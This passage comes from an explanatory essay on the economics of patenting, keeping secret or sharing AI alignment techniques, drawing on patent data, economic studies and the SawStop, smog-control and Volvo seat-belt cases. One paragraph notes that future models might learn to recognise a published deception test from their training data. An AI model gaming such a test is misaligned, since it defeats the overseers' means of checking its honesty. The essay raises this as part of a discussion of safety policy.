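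Rivals may also find the technique themselves, perhaps with the help of AI agents. A company may even get most of the benefit just from learning that a competitor has solved a problem, because it then knows the problem is worth working on.

In distillation, a rival copies what a model does without learning how the developer trained it. The rival sends the model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. If a secret technique makes the first model answer "I don't know" to questions it would otherwise get wrong, the rival can collect thousands of these answers and train on them. The rival's model may then seem just as honest to most customers.

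A rival that distills a developer's model does not get the alignment technique itself. The rival's model may go back to bluffing on questions unlike the ones it was trained on, and the rival will have to copy again when the developer improves the original. Distillation reveals even less about methods for checking a model, because an internal test for deception leaves little trace in the model's answers.

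A rival that copies only a model's behaviour may hurt the developer's income about as much as one that copies the technique. If customers can't tell the copy from the original, they won't pay extra for the original, however well the developer guards its method. A patent on the training method wouldn't help, because the rival gets the behaviour without following the patented steps. The developer can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but it then has to detect the copying among a large number of ordinary questions.

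Secrecy probably works best for testing and monitoring methods, which rivals cannot see or imitate from outside. However, customers may not pay much for a safety claim that nobody else can check.

### What developers patent

Companies are filing far more patents on generative AI. WIPO counted 37,808 newly published patent families (groups of applications that cover the same invention) in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. Those on large language models rose from 881 in 2023 to more than 14,100 in 2025. Inventors in China account for most of the total, but the American figure also rose, from about 1,185 families in 2023 to more than 4,380 in 2025. Applications are usually published 18 months after filing, so most of these applicants must have applied before the Desjardins decision, and the increase began when the law looked less favourable than it does now.

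The leading AI developers differ greatly in how much they file. The table gives their holdings, with two other companies for comparison.

| Company | Patents or filings | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 | Generative AI families published from 2014 to 2025 |
| Alphabet, which owns Google | 1,083 | The same |
| Microsoft | 865 | The same |
| OpenAI | 35 | Filings worldwide, late 2025 |
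| Anthropic | 39 or 61 | Patents of all kinds, by two commercial counts |

The figures for Anthropic come from patent analysis companies and deserve little weight. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counted 61 patents in September 2025 and described them as mainly about networking, software and computer systems. GreyB's *Anthropic patents* gives 39, perhaps because it counts related applications differently. On either count, Anthropic holds few patents for a company of its size.

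OpenAI had only 35 patent filings by late 2025, which WIPO takes as a sign that the company relies mainly on secrecy and speed. The IPKat had argued in 2024 that OpenAI's reputation for relying on trade secrets was years out of date, since it already had nine American patents and had pursued them quickly, but WIPO's later figures support that reputation. OpenAI has also promised to use its patents only defensively, so it may want them mostly as protection against lawsuits.

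None of these totals shows how many patents cover alignment techniques. OpenAI's patents mostly cover features users can see, such as editing text, producing images and writing code. One of them claims a method of generating and editing text that ends with "aligning the language model" by further training on data such as labelled examples or demonstrations. But the claim also requires particular steps for receiving instructions, setting the model's parameters and replacing part of the text, so a rival that only trained its model to be better aligned would not infringe it.

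This choice of subject makes sense because OpenAI can find out whether a competitor's product lets users edit text in a certain way, but would struggle to find out how the competitor aligned its model. Companies have more reason to patent what they can see others using, which excludes many alignment techniques.

### What developers publish and withhold

Large technology companies used to combine patents with a good deal of openness. According to Calvin and Leung, openness attracted researchers and free software attracted cloud computing customers. Although they might have gained from stronger patents, Google, Amazon and Facebook told the Supreme Court in 2014 that patents on abstract software ideas impaired innovation.

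Developers have since become more secretive about how they build their best models, but not to the same extent about alignment. For example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, training data or computing used, citing competition as well as safety. Yet it explained how OpenAI had used a second model, given written rules, to reward GPT-4 for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

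The safety papers that Delaney and colleagues counted fit this pattern, since the largest group was about training with human feedback, which also improves products. Developers may have published the general method but withheld the details that make it work well in a commercial model, such as the exact data and settings, and a count of papers would not show this.

Developers also share some work without publishing it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done with outside evaluators. This allows some checking without revealing the work to rivals.

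Developers could always have kept their alignment techniques secret, so they would probably have published fewer of them if they had expected to earn much from exclusivity. Customers may not have been willing to pay enough for exclusive techniques to outweigh the benefits of publishing, such as easier recruitment. Alternatively, developers may have published only the techniques they could not profit from, and never started research that they expected rivals to copy. Published papers are not enough to tell which explanation is right, because they leave out secret techniques and research that was never started.

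## What is lost when other developers cannot use a technique?

When an exclusive right works, other developers go without the technique for as long as the right lasts. Some of them may have accidents that the technique would have prevented, and outside researchers may never do the work that would have improved it. The argument's fifth premise is that the extra research is worth more than these losses. Economists have measured the lost research in other industries, but nobody has measured the lost safety in AI. Simple arithmetic shows how large that loss could be.

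### Five developers and one technique

In a hypothetical example, five developers each have a 2% chance of causing a serious accident in any given year, and a new alignment technique cuts that chance to 0.5% for any developer that uses it. If accidents at different companies are independent, the chance of at least one accident in a year is 9.6% without the technique (1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>). That chance falls to 8.2% if only the inventor uses the technique (1 − 0.995 × 0.98<sup>4</sup>), and to 2.5% if all five use it (1 − 0.995<sup>5</sup>).

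Exclusive use therefore removes 1.4 percentage points of risk, while shared use removes 7.1. An exclusive right could still reduce risk overall by making the technique more likely to exist. Suppose someone will invent it with probability *q* if everyone can use it, and with probability *r* if the inventor can keep it. Exclusivity is better only if

*r* × 1.4 > *q* × 7.1

so *r* has to be about five times *q*. If the technique has a one in ten chance of turning up anyway, exclusivity must raise that to slightly better than even. If it already has a one in five chance, no exclusive right can make up for the lost use, because even certain invention would not be enough. Over a whole programme of research, exclusive rights would have to produce a little more than four new techniques for each one that developers would have invented without them.

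The owner can lower this threshold by selling licences. The table shows how much the exclusive right must raise the chance that the technique is invented, depending on how many developers end up using it.

| Developers using the technique | Yearly chance of at least one accident | Required increase in the chance of invention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | |
| Inventor only | 8.2% | 5.2 times |
| Inventor and one rival | 6.8% | 2.6 times |
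| Inventor and two rivals | 5.4% | 1.7 times |
| Inventor and three rivals | 3.9% | 1.3 times |
| All five | 2.5% | None |

If all four rivals buy a licence, nobody goes without the technique, and any increase in invention is a gain. But a rival will pay no more than the technique adds to its own profit, and the owner will want at least as much as it expects to lose in business by licensing. The owner may therefore earn more by keeping a technique that customers care about a lot. It loses little by licensing one that mainly protects people who aren't customers, but rivals may not want that technique even at a low price if it makes their models slower or more expensive to train. Manufacturers can turn down a safety invention, as several did with a brake for table saws (covered in *What happened when safety inventions were patented?*).

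The table also assumes that rivals never get the technique, although exclusivity often ends before a technique becomes obsolete. In the earlier $40 million example, the technique was useful for three years, rivals needed six months to copy it, and the developer needed 32 months of exclusivity to cover its costs. If exclusivity ended after exactly 32 months, exclusivity would have to make the technique's development about three times as likely, rather than five times.

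The hurdle also depends on who invents the technique. A developer that does a lot of alignment research may already be the most careful of the five. If its yearly risk is 1% instead of 2%, and the technique still cuts the risk of any developer that uses it by three quarters, exclusivity has to make the invention about nine times as likely. If the inventor instead has the most powerful models and a yearly risk of 6%, the hurdle drops to about 2.4 times.

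Exclusivity might also draw customers away from the less safe developers. That would reduce the loss if accidents happen mostly when customers use a model, but it would help much less with accidents during training or internal testing, which can happen even at a company with few customers.

### When later researchers need permission

The other loss is follow-on research, which builds on an earlier invention. If one company had controlled RLHF, for example, anyone else with an idea for improving it would have needed that company's permission.

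Williams uses gene patents to illustrate a simple model of how this affects later inventors. One company has made a basic discovery, and others have ideas for products based on it. Each goes ahead if it expects the product's profit to exceed the cost of the research.

If the discovery is free to use, a later inventor needs no permission, but other companies may copy her product. She can protect it with probability δ, and earns nothing if she fails. If the first company has patented the discovery, she needs a licence. The patent keeps her imitators out too, since they would also need a licence, but she keeps only a share λ of the profit. When her research has a chance *p* of success and an uncopied product would earn Π, she expects

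*p* × δ × Π under open access, and *p* × λ × Π under the patent.

More inventors therefore go ahead under open access when δ is greater than λ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a start-up wants to turn a large developer's method for detecting deception into a monitor for banks. The work has an even chance of success, and the monitor would earn $20 million if nobody copied it. If the method is free to use and the start-up has a 60% chance of keeping imitators out, it expects to earn $6 million. If the method is patented and a licence leaves the start-up with 40% of the profit, it expects only $4 million. If the monitor costs $5 million to develop, the start-up will go ahead only if the method is free to use.

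The start-up's share may be small because the model assumes the two companies bargain after the start-up has done its research. By then the start-up can't get its $5 million back, so the owner can demand a large part of the profit. The economists Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer showed that this problem disappears if the companies agree on the right terms before the research starts. But the start-up would then face Arrow's problem of selling an idea without giving it away.

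Open access can be better for the public even when a patent would attract more inventors. A patent on the basic discovery keeps imitators out of every product based on it, so buyers always pay a monopoly price. Without the patent, competition lowers the price of some of those products. In Williams's model, a patent therefore does more good than harm only if it increases follow-on invention by enough to outweigh the higher prices. The model assumes the basic discovery has already been made, so it leaves out any effect of the patent on whether someone makes it.

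The model unexpectedly lends some support to exclusive rights in alignment. Rivals can often copy alignment methods easily, which makes δ low, so a start-up might do better as the licensee of a patent owner who keeps out the start-up's imitators. However, the owner would need to know who was using the method, which is difficult when companies train models in private. Many people who improve alignment techniques work at universities and charities and do not expect a profit, so they gain nothing from protection against imitators, and having to ask for a licence can only slow them down.

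### Could an owner coordinate later research?

In 1977, the legal scholar Edmund Kitch argued that patents could encourage follow-on research because the owner of a basic patent profits from improvements to the invention. The owner therefore has a reason to organise the work and to stop several companies from racing to make the same improvement. *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2015) combines this idea with the risk that bargaining fails, in a model of two companies that could each develop an improvement.

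Suppose the improvement costs $8 million to develop and is worth $10 million to whichever company patents it. One company working alone would make $2 million. If two companies try, each has a 50% chance of getting the patent and would lose $3 million on average. Neither knows what the other will do, so in the model each goes ahead with a probability of 40%. There is then a 36% chance that neither develops the improvement. The owner of a patent on the underlying method could prevent this by licensing the method to only one of them.

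A patent owner may not know what an improvement is worth, and so may ask for a licence fee that developers refuse. Suppose the improvement is worth either $10 million or $14 million, and only the companies that might develop it know which. They would accept a fee of $2 million at either value, but a fee of $6 million only if the improvement is worth $14 million. If the two values are equally likely, the owner earns more on average by asking for $6 million, and half the time nobody develops the improvement. Without the patent, someone would develop it 81% of the time. But if the higher value has a one in five chance, the owner earns more on average by asking for $2 million. Someone then always develops the improvement, compared with 71% of the time without the patent.

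In alignment, the owner of a technique might usefully coordinate expensive projects that no company wants to duplicate, such as testing a method on several of the largest models. Cheap research needs less coordination. If AI agents can develop an improvement for $1 million, two companies can both afford to try, and neither holds back for fear that the other will finish first.

### What happened to later research in other fields

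Biomedical researchers report that patents seldom stop them. Williams describes interviews, published in 2003, with 70 people who worked in biomedical research or handled its patents. They agreed that patents had become harder to navigate, but almost nobody had abandoned a worthwhile project because of them. They bought licences, invented around the patents, moved work abroad or used the technique without permission. Companies often tolerated unauthorised use by universities, since a lawsuit would bring them little money and bad publicity.

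In a later survey, 10% of academic biomedical researchers cited unreasonable terms for something they needed as a reason for not pursuing a project, and 3% cited the number of patents. Only 5% regularly checked whether a patent covered what they used. Academics who study alignment might ignore patents just as easily, but a start-up would take a larger risk by doing so. Researchers can't get around secrecy this way, because they can't use a method they don't know about.

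These surveys also miss projects that a patent kept anyone from thinking of. Galasso and Schankerman got closer to an experiment by using the way American courts assign judges. When a patent dispute reaches the Federal Circuit, a computer picks three judges at random. Some judges strike down patents more readily than others, so whether a patent survives depends partly on luck. Later applicants still have to cite a relevant patent after a court has struck it down, so the two economists could use citations to compare how much research followed patents that survived and patents that didn't.

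Striking down a patent raised later citations to it by about 50% on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests it came from new research rather than publicity about the case. For medical instruments, counts of new products in public records also showed more innovation after a patent was struck down.

The effect varied widely around the average, and for most patents it was undetectable. The increase came from computers and communications, electronics and medical instruments, with none in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. It also came entirely from patents owned by large firms, and small firms did the extra research. Galasso and Schankerman think bargaining fails most often in these cases, particularly in fields where a product combines many inventions with different owners.

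AI fits this description well because it is a branch of computing in which a few large developers might own techniques that many small companies want to improve. But patents that reach the Federal Circuit are unusually valuable, and cancelling a patent is different from never granting it, because the inventor has already responded to the incentive. An alignment technique could also be nearly obsolete in the time it took research to pick up in these industries, though alignment researchers may start building on a new method much sooner.

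Gene patents did not have the same effect. In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, Sampat and Williams (2019) linked the DNA sequences in patent applications to later scientific and commercial work on the same genes. Companies tended to patent genes that already looked more valuable, so comparing patented and unpatented genes would have been misleading. Instead, they compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications. In a second test, they used the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others. Both tests suggested that, on average, the patents had no substantial effect on later research.

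Yet an earlier study by Williams found a substantial loss of later research and product development when Celera, a company that competed with a public project to sequence human genes, restricted the use of its gene data by means other than patents. Galasso and Schankerman report losses of roughly 20 to 40% in that study and in one by Fiona Murray and Scott Stern, who measured how often scientists cited a paper before and after its authors received a patent on the same discovery.

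The gene patent study may have found no loss because the patent office had published all the applications it covered, granted or not. Researchers could read them all, while Celera could control who saw its data and on what terms. If that is the reason, a secret alignment technique would hold back later research more than a patented one. But the explanation doesn't fit Murray and Stern's result, since the scientists in their study had already published their discoveries.

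The length and breadth of a patent may matter too. *Intellectual Property Rights Protection and Innovation* (2025) studied the extensions that the American patent office grants to make up for its own delays. The office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, so the length of each extension depends partly on chance. Longer extensions reduced follow-on innovation, especially when the patent had broad claims.

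Extending a patent adds years at the end of its life, when most alignment techniques would be obsolete, so the result about breadth is probably more relevant. A patent on one particular way of training a model to admit uncertainty would leave other researchers plenty to work on, but a patent covering every method could block most of that research if a court upheld it.

### Patents compared with secrecy

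Most of these studies compare patented inventions with ones that anyone can read about and use. But a developer that does not patent its technique may keep it secret, and a patent can help later researchers more than secrecy would. *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018) found that publishing patents spread a substantial amount of knowledge and reduced the overlap between inventors' technologies. Researchers who can see what others have done are less likely to repeat it.

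Publication can also bring in licensees. According to Williams, when the United States began to publish most applications early, in 2000, biomedical companies became 20% less likely to license an invention after the grant, but significantly more likely to license it between publication and the grant. For an alignment technique that will soon be out of date, an earlier licence could prevent more accidents. Patents may also spread knowledge between countries. *Foreign technological entry, intellectual property rights, and technology diffusion* (De Grazia, Herman and Ju, 2024) found that when a foreign company received its first American patent, American inventors became more likely to cite its work, though a citation doesn't show that they were free to use the invention.

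Some of the most direct evidence on secrecy comes from the Second World War. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies an American programme that ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. Anyone who disclosed one risked up to two years in prison. The patent office lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once in November 1945, so inventions from early in the war had usually been secret for years and those from 1945 only for months.

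Gross compared how often later patents cited the two groups, after allowing for differences between technical fields and years. Among companies outside the government's wartime research programme, secret inventions from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by a later patent than those from 1940. The difference came from citing patents filed three or four years after the original invention, and faded for later ones. Gross concludes that secrecy deprived these companies' inventions of a generation of follow-on work, but that other inventors did not forget them permanently. Secrecy had delayed patents on inventions from 1940 and 1941 by about two and a half years, nearly as long as the developer in the $40 million example needed to keep its technique to itself.

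Secrecy also kept inventions off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for chemical terms that first appeared in the titles of wartime patents. About one in ten terms from non-secret patents appeared in the catalogues, but almost none from secret patents did in 1944 and 1946. By 1949, there was no significant difference.

However, the loss of citations did not appear in the full sample, or among companies in the government research programme. Those companies could ask permission to show secret inventions to others, especially military suppliers. This limited sharing may have kept some follow-on research going, although Gross did not test that explanation. Compulsory secrecy was also harsher than ordinary secrecy, because a company under an order might be unable to sell its invention. An AI developer can use a secret technique in its own products and keep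 improving it.

The evidence on follow-on research is less direct for ordinary secrecy. Ganglmair and Reimers estimated that when an average state adopted the trade secrets law, patents on processes fell by about 5% and patents on products by only 0.6%. They could not observe the inventions that companies kept secret, so they simulated the effect on later research. In the simulation, stronger protection for secrets leads to more inventions, some of which outsiders can work out. But companies also keep secret inventions that patents would have revealed, which does the most harm when the invention is a process.

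In the simulation, moderate protection increased total welfare, but very strong protection reduced it. The best level of protection was higher when research was expensive. If that holds for alignment, secrecy does more good for costly research than for work that AI agents can do cheaply. But the simulation's results depend on its assumptions, such as a two in three chance that later inventors can use a patented invention. The measured shift to secrecy also came from fields such as chemicals and drugs. It was too small to distinguish from zero in telecommunications, semiconductors and other complex technologies, which AI resembles more closely.

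### Techniques that outsiders cannot check

Even a secret technique that no rival wants can do harm if it doesn't work. The developer that invented it has reasons to believe in it, and may test it only on its own models and in ways its own staff think of. Wen and colleagues found that a method that works in a small experiment may do little for a production model. If the developer publishes the technique, other developers and academics can test it on many more models.

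Suppose a technique cuts a developer's yearly risk from 2% to 0.5% if it works, but has a one in three chance of containing a hidden flaw. The developer trusts it enough to give its models access to more sensitive systems, so if the technique is flawed, the risk rises to 4%. The average risk is then about 1.7%, barely better than the 2% without the technique. If outside researchers found the flaw first, the developer could drop the technique and stay at 2%, which would bring the average down to 1%. On these invented figures, most of the technique's value to its own inventor depends on outside scrutiny.

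A patent allows some scrutiny, though its description may leave out the data and settings that outsiders would need to repeat the work. Confidential assessments, like those OpenAI has arranged, are much better than nothing, but the developer decides who examines the technique and how much they see. An assessor who depends on the developer for access also has some reason to soften her findings.

Publishing a safeguard allows outside scrutiny, but it also risks letting attackers study it. Wartime secrecy orders on patents suggest that an organisation can keep such knowledge from spreading. Gross tracked new technical words from the titles of secret patents and found that their use in books jumped only after the orders ended in 1945. But people who broke those orders could be imprisoned, and AI developers have much weaker ways to prevent leaks.

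Publishing a training method that makes a model more honest is less likely to help attackers, because most users could not use their knowledge of the method against the model. Publishing a test for deception is riskier, because later models might learn to recognise the test if a description of it ends up in their training data. A developer could publish the test's general method and withhold the exact questions, much as cryptographers publish a cipher and keep only the key secret.

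When publication would help attackers, a patent is the wrong form of protection because it makes the technique public. If the developer shares the technique in confidence, each additional company that receives it makes a leak more likely, so sharing it with only some companies may be sensible. In the five-developer example, sharing it with two rivals would provide about 60% of the risk reduction from sharing it with all four.

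## What happened when safety inventions were patented?

An American inventor enforced his patents on a brake for table saws, US carmakers shared their smog-control patents with one another, and Volvo let its rivals use its patented seat belt for free. The saw patents probably helped the inventor raise money, but they kept a rival's working saw off the American market. Volvo developed its belt without needing to stop anyone from copying it. Government rules did much to put seat belts and smog controls into American cars. No federal rule has required the saw brake, and most new table saws still lack one.

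### SawStop kept its patents

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999, Stephen Gass invented a way to stop the blade when it touches skin. Gass was a patent lawyer with a doctorate in physics who did woodworking as a hobby, a safety regulator writes in *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*.

The saw puts an electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity better than dry wood, so a touch changes the signal and sets off a brake, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested the brake with a probe that stood in for a finger and measured cuts 1.5 to 2.8 millimetres deep (*Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws*, 2023). Cuts shallower than about 4 millimetres generally heal without complications.

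Gass founded SawStop in 2000 to market the brake to toolmakers. *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018), a decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit, recounts the talks that followed. By mid-2001, Black & Decker, Bosch and Ryobi had all expressed interest in using the brake on some of their saws, and by January 2002 Ryobi had a preliminary agreement. By June 2002, all three had withdrawn, some for reasons that seemed trivial.

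Some in the industry doubted the brake was ready. A representative of the toolmaker Delta called it experimental, according to CNN Money (2005), and critics said that it went off too often for no reason, ruining a $70 blade each time. Gass had not found this to be true, and neither had a woodworking teacher who used a prototype in his classes for months.

Gass gave a different explanation, telling a newspaper in 2004 that toolmakers did not want to refit their production lines and, more importantly, feared lawsuits. Once saws with brakes were on sale, someone who lost a finger to an ordinary saw could argue that its manufacturer should have fitted one. SawStop's vice president recalled a talk that a Black & Decker representative gave to defence lawyers in 2001, and took its message to be that if no manufacturer adopted the brake, the industry could argue in court that it wasn't viable.

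If Gass was right, liability discouraged safety instead of encouraging it as it usually does, because adopting the safer device would have exposed these companies to more claims over the saws they had already sold. For the same reason, an AI developer might hesitate to adopt a technique that shows its earlier models could have been safer.

SawStop sued the toolmakers in 2014, alleging that they had jointly boycotted the brake. Four years earlier, a former Ryobi engineer had testified that the industry colluded against SawStop in a secret vote at a 2001 trade association meeting. The courts rejected the boycott claim because SawStop had waited too long to sue, so they never decided whether one had happened. At that stage, the Fourth Circuit also had to recount the facts in the light most favourable to SawStop.

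### Did SawStop need its patents to raise money?

After the talks failed, Gass gave up his law practice and raised $2 million from angel investors, wealthy individuals who back young companies. He hired a factory in Taiwan to build the saws, and the first came off the assembly line in autumn 2004. According to LAist's *Sharp Edge*, Gass later said that SawStop sold more cabinet saws, the large type found in serious workshops, than any other company in the country.

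The patents probably mattered to the investors. Without them, a large toolmaker could have waited to see whether SawStop's saws sold, then fitted the same brake to its own saws and charged less. But Gass had invented the brake years before SawStop's first saw went on sale, and had shown it to the industry in 2000. The outside money helped him manufacture saws, so the case is better evidence that patents help a small company bring a safety device to market than that they attract money for research.

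As far as the CPSC knows, no other company sold a saw with this kind of protection in the United States until Bosch introduced its Reaxx, which uses an explosive charge to drop the blade below the table. In the CPSC's tests, it worked about as well as SawStop's brake, with cuts of 1.8 to 2.5 millimetres.

In July 2015, SawStop complained to the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents. In January 2017, the commission barred Bosch from importing its Reaxx saws or selling imported ones (*Issuance of a Limited Exclusion Order and a Cease and Desist Order*, 2017). The order applied to saws covered by any of six claims in two SawStop patents. Two years later, the commission refused a request to change its orders.

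Gass said in a SawStop statement that the company had defended its hard work and investment. This is the usual argument for exclusive rights, but SawStop had already had more than ten years of sales to earn back its investment. American woodworkers lost a second effective safety device, and Bosch was still not selling one in the United States in 2023.

### The injuries and the federal rule

Between 2010 and 2021, American emergency departments treated an estimated 29,500 to 34,600 people a year for injuries from table-saw blades. The CPSC found no significant trend. A closer study of 2017 estimated 26,500 emergency department cases that year, including about 2,800 amputations. The total was about 49,000 when people treated elsewhere, such as in doctors' offices, were included.

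The industry had adopted a cheaper safety measure during this period. From 2010, its voluntary standard required new saws to have an improved blade guard and a riving knife, a metal plate behind the blade that helps stop the wood from jumping back at the user. Yet injuries did not fall, partly because people often remove the guard to see the blade better or make certain cuts.

SawStop's founders had asked the CPSC in April 2003 to require better protection on all table saws. The agency began work on a rule in 2011, proposed one in 2017 and revised it in 2023. The 2023 version would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres when a test probe approached the blade at one metre per second. The CPSC estimated the benefits would exceed costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year, assuming the technology would eliminate 90% of the cost of blade injuries.

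Patents were only one reason few saws had a brake. The cheapest table saws cost less than $140, and the CPSC expected the rule to push their price to $400 or more. SawStop's cheapest saw cost $900. Even if SawStop had given away its patents, each saw would still have needed a sensor, a brake and a frame strong enough for the sudden stop. Nobody has worked out how many injuries happened because the patents kept rivals out and how many would have happened anyway because buyers wanted a cheap saw.

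The patents became a major argument against the rule. Toolmakers and others objected that the rule would create a monopoly by forcing every manufacturer to license SawStop's technology or stop selling table saws. The CPSC replied that companies could meet the standard any way they liked and would have three years to do so. The agency had no power to make SawStop license its patents.

*Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024) reports that several companies told the CPSC that SawStop had refused to license its safety technology to them. The German group TTS Tooltechnic Systems had bought SawStop and its patents in July 2017. On 28 February 2024, SawStop offered to give US patent 9,724,840 to the public on the day the rule took effect (SawStop, 2024). Its chief executive, Matt Howard, said opponents of the rule had called this patent the main obstacle to making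 safer saws. Pro Tool Reviews' *SawStop to Release 840 Patent to the Public* reports that he also told the CPSC that the company had a right to profit from its innovation.

Two of the agency's commissioners, Peter Feldman and Douglas Dziak, were not persuaded. In *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop's Intention to Act as a "Gatekeeper"* (2024), they pointed out that the offer covered one of more than 100 patents. SawStop had also just sued Felder, an equipment maker whose saw uses electromagnets to pull the blade down before it touches the user. The agency's staff had named Felder's system as a possible competitor to SawStop's.

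In August 2025 the agency, by then led by Feldman as acting chairman, announced that it would drop the rule. In *CPSC Withdraws Rules That Are Outdated, Fail to Advance Safety* (2025), he said the agency would not "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors". The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, had also recommended rolling back the proposed standard. This angered a consumer group quoted in Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*. The CPSC formally withdrew the proposal on 29 September 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), so the condition for SawStop's offer was never met.

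A rule that requires a safety technique makes a patent on it more valuable, because companies must deal with the patent's owner to comply. Regulators may therefore hesitate to pass such a rule. An AI developer with exclusive rights to an important alignment technique could meet the same reluctance if it asks governments to require the technique. An offer to license every relevant patent before the rule is passed might be more convincing than SawStop's offer to release one of its patents afterwards.

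### Carmakers shared their smog-control patents

In the 1950s, scientists identified car exhaust as a major source of the smog in Los Angeles. The American carmakers agreed in 1953 to research the problem together, according to Pop History Dig. In 1955, they signed a cross-licensing agreement that let each company use the others' smog-control patents without paying royalties.

An agreement like this guarantees that inventions spread but gives companies little reason to invent first. Suppose a law is about to require a smog device on every new car, and one carmaker could develop it for $20 million. If its rivals sell five million cars a year, an exclusive patent and a royalty of $5 a car would bring in $25 million a year. Under a free cross-licence, the carmaker would earn no royalties and its rivals could use the device immediately, so each company would do better to wait for another to pay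 for the research.

The carmakers could have avoided this problem by sharing the cost of the research as well as its results, and they said they were working together. But a group that does all of an industry's research can also decide to do it slowly, since no member has to fear that a competitor will get ahead.

In January 1969, the US government sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay smog controls. The court's opinion in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* (1969) summarises the charge as a conspiracy to eliminate competition in developing, making and installing this equipment, and in buying patents on it from others.

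The government said the carmakers finally fitted smog controls only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. It also accused them of using the cross-licence to hold down what they paid outsiders for patents. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* adds that the carmakers rejected exhaust controls developed by W. R. Grace and American Machine & Foundry and adopted two systems of their own.

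The carmakers denied wrongdoing and described their work as a joint effort to advance the technology. Chrysler warned that the charges would discourage the cooperation needed to reduce pollution. This defence had some merit, since a way to cut smog does more good if every carmaker can use it.

No court ruled on the government's charges. After eight months of negotiation, the two sides agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. The court entered it on 29 October 1969 without hearing testimony or making any finding of fact. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) states that the revised decree was also entered this way. The 1969 decree barred the carmakers from exchanging confidential information about their emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

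In 1981, the government and the carmakers tried to let the decree lapse. The judge approved, but then withdrew his approval because they had not followed the legally required procedure, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1982).

Private and public plaintiffs also sued over the delay but had little more success in proving it. In *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973), the plaintiffs relied on the 1955 agreement but conceded that proof of any specific delay was not at issue and that the carmakers had not conspired to prevent other companies from making smog controls.

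This case supports the argument for exclusive rights more than the other two do. The carmakers had agreed to give up the advantage of inventing first, and the government thought they were slow to invent. According to the government, outsiders who had not signed the agreement forced them to act. These outsiders had paid for their own research, presumably in the hope of selling devices or patents.

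However, the alleged conspiracy would explain the slow progress even without the cross-licence. If companies have agreed not to install a device until everyone is ready, the inventor gains little from a patent on it. Exclusive rights would also have been worth little before California began to regulate emissions, because a driver who paid for a smog device still breathed the exhaust from everyone else's car. The state's rules created a market for smog controls and later became the basis of the federal rules, according to Ate Up With Motor's *Before the Muskie Act*.

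The toolmakers responded to SawStop with a similar arrangement. In December 2003, they gave notice of a joint venture to develop their own protection against blade injuries and share the resulting intellectual property. But their trade association, commenting on the CPSC's 2017 proposal, said that various alternatives to SawStop's detection system had not been developed into a practical form. Sharing may have weakened the incentive to invent, but SawStop's patents may also have made some designs too risky to pursue.

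Both arrangements somewhat resemble the plan by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to work together on safety. The three developers could share techniques and still compete over how quickly and how well they apply them. The carmakers were accused of, among other things, coordinating when to install smog controls, which did not help another company use an invention.

### Volvo let its rivals copy its seat belt

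Volvo was already advertising its cars as safe in the late 1950s. Its chief executive, who had recently lost a relative in a car crash, hired Nils Bohlin as the company's first chief safety engineer, according to Priceonomics. Bohlin, who had designed ejector seats for fighter jets, developed a single belt that held both the chest and the hips and that people could fasten with one hand. Volvo began fitting the belt in its cars in 1959.

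Calloway reports in *Volvo Patented the Three-Point Seat Belt in 1959* that Bohlin solved the problem in about a year and that Volvo applied for a US patent on 17 August 1959. Berg (2022) notes in *Sixty years of Volvo's seatbelt patent* that the patent office granted it on 10 July 1962.

It is not clear exactly what Volvo then granted to its rivals. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* says the company waived its patent rights, Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* says it gave the patent to the world for free, and Berg calls it an "open patent". These phrases could describe a licence that each company had to request, a public promise not to sue or the complete surrender of the patent. *Can a technique be patented, licensed freely and still pay its inventor?* covers how far such promises bind the companies that make them.

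The timing of the gift is uncertain too. Volvo Group's account ties it to the belt's invention in 1959, while Berg and Priceonomics link it to the patent granted in 1962. The difference matters little in the United States. Volvo could not have enforced an American patent before July 1962, so American carmakers could have copied the belt for the first three years even without a promise from Volvo.

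Other carmakers evidently did not rush to adopt Volvo's belt. SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* reports that the belt met with scepticism at first, and that Volvo ran years of tests to show that it worked, including a 1967 study of 28,000 accidents. Seat belts became standard in new American cars only in 1968, when a federal safety standard began to require them, nine years after Volvo first fitted its belt and more than five years after the patent was granted. Free access had not been enough to put the belt in every car, though some carmakers might have adopted it by then without the law.

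Volvo Cars credits the waiver with saving more than a million lives. That is too much credit, since the total presumably includes people in Volvo's own cars and people whose cars had belts because the law required them. The American patent would also have expired in July 1979 under the rules of the time, so in the United States the waiver can have made a difference only to cars built before then, and only where a carmaker would otherwise have refused to pay a royalty or used a worse belt.

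Volvo's decision still removed a possible obstacle. When the American government required seat belts, it did not have to worry about giving Volvo a monopoly, a worry the CPSC had with SawStop. Carmakers could use a good design without negotiating a license.

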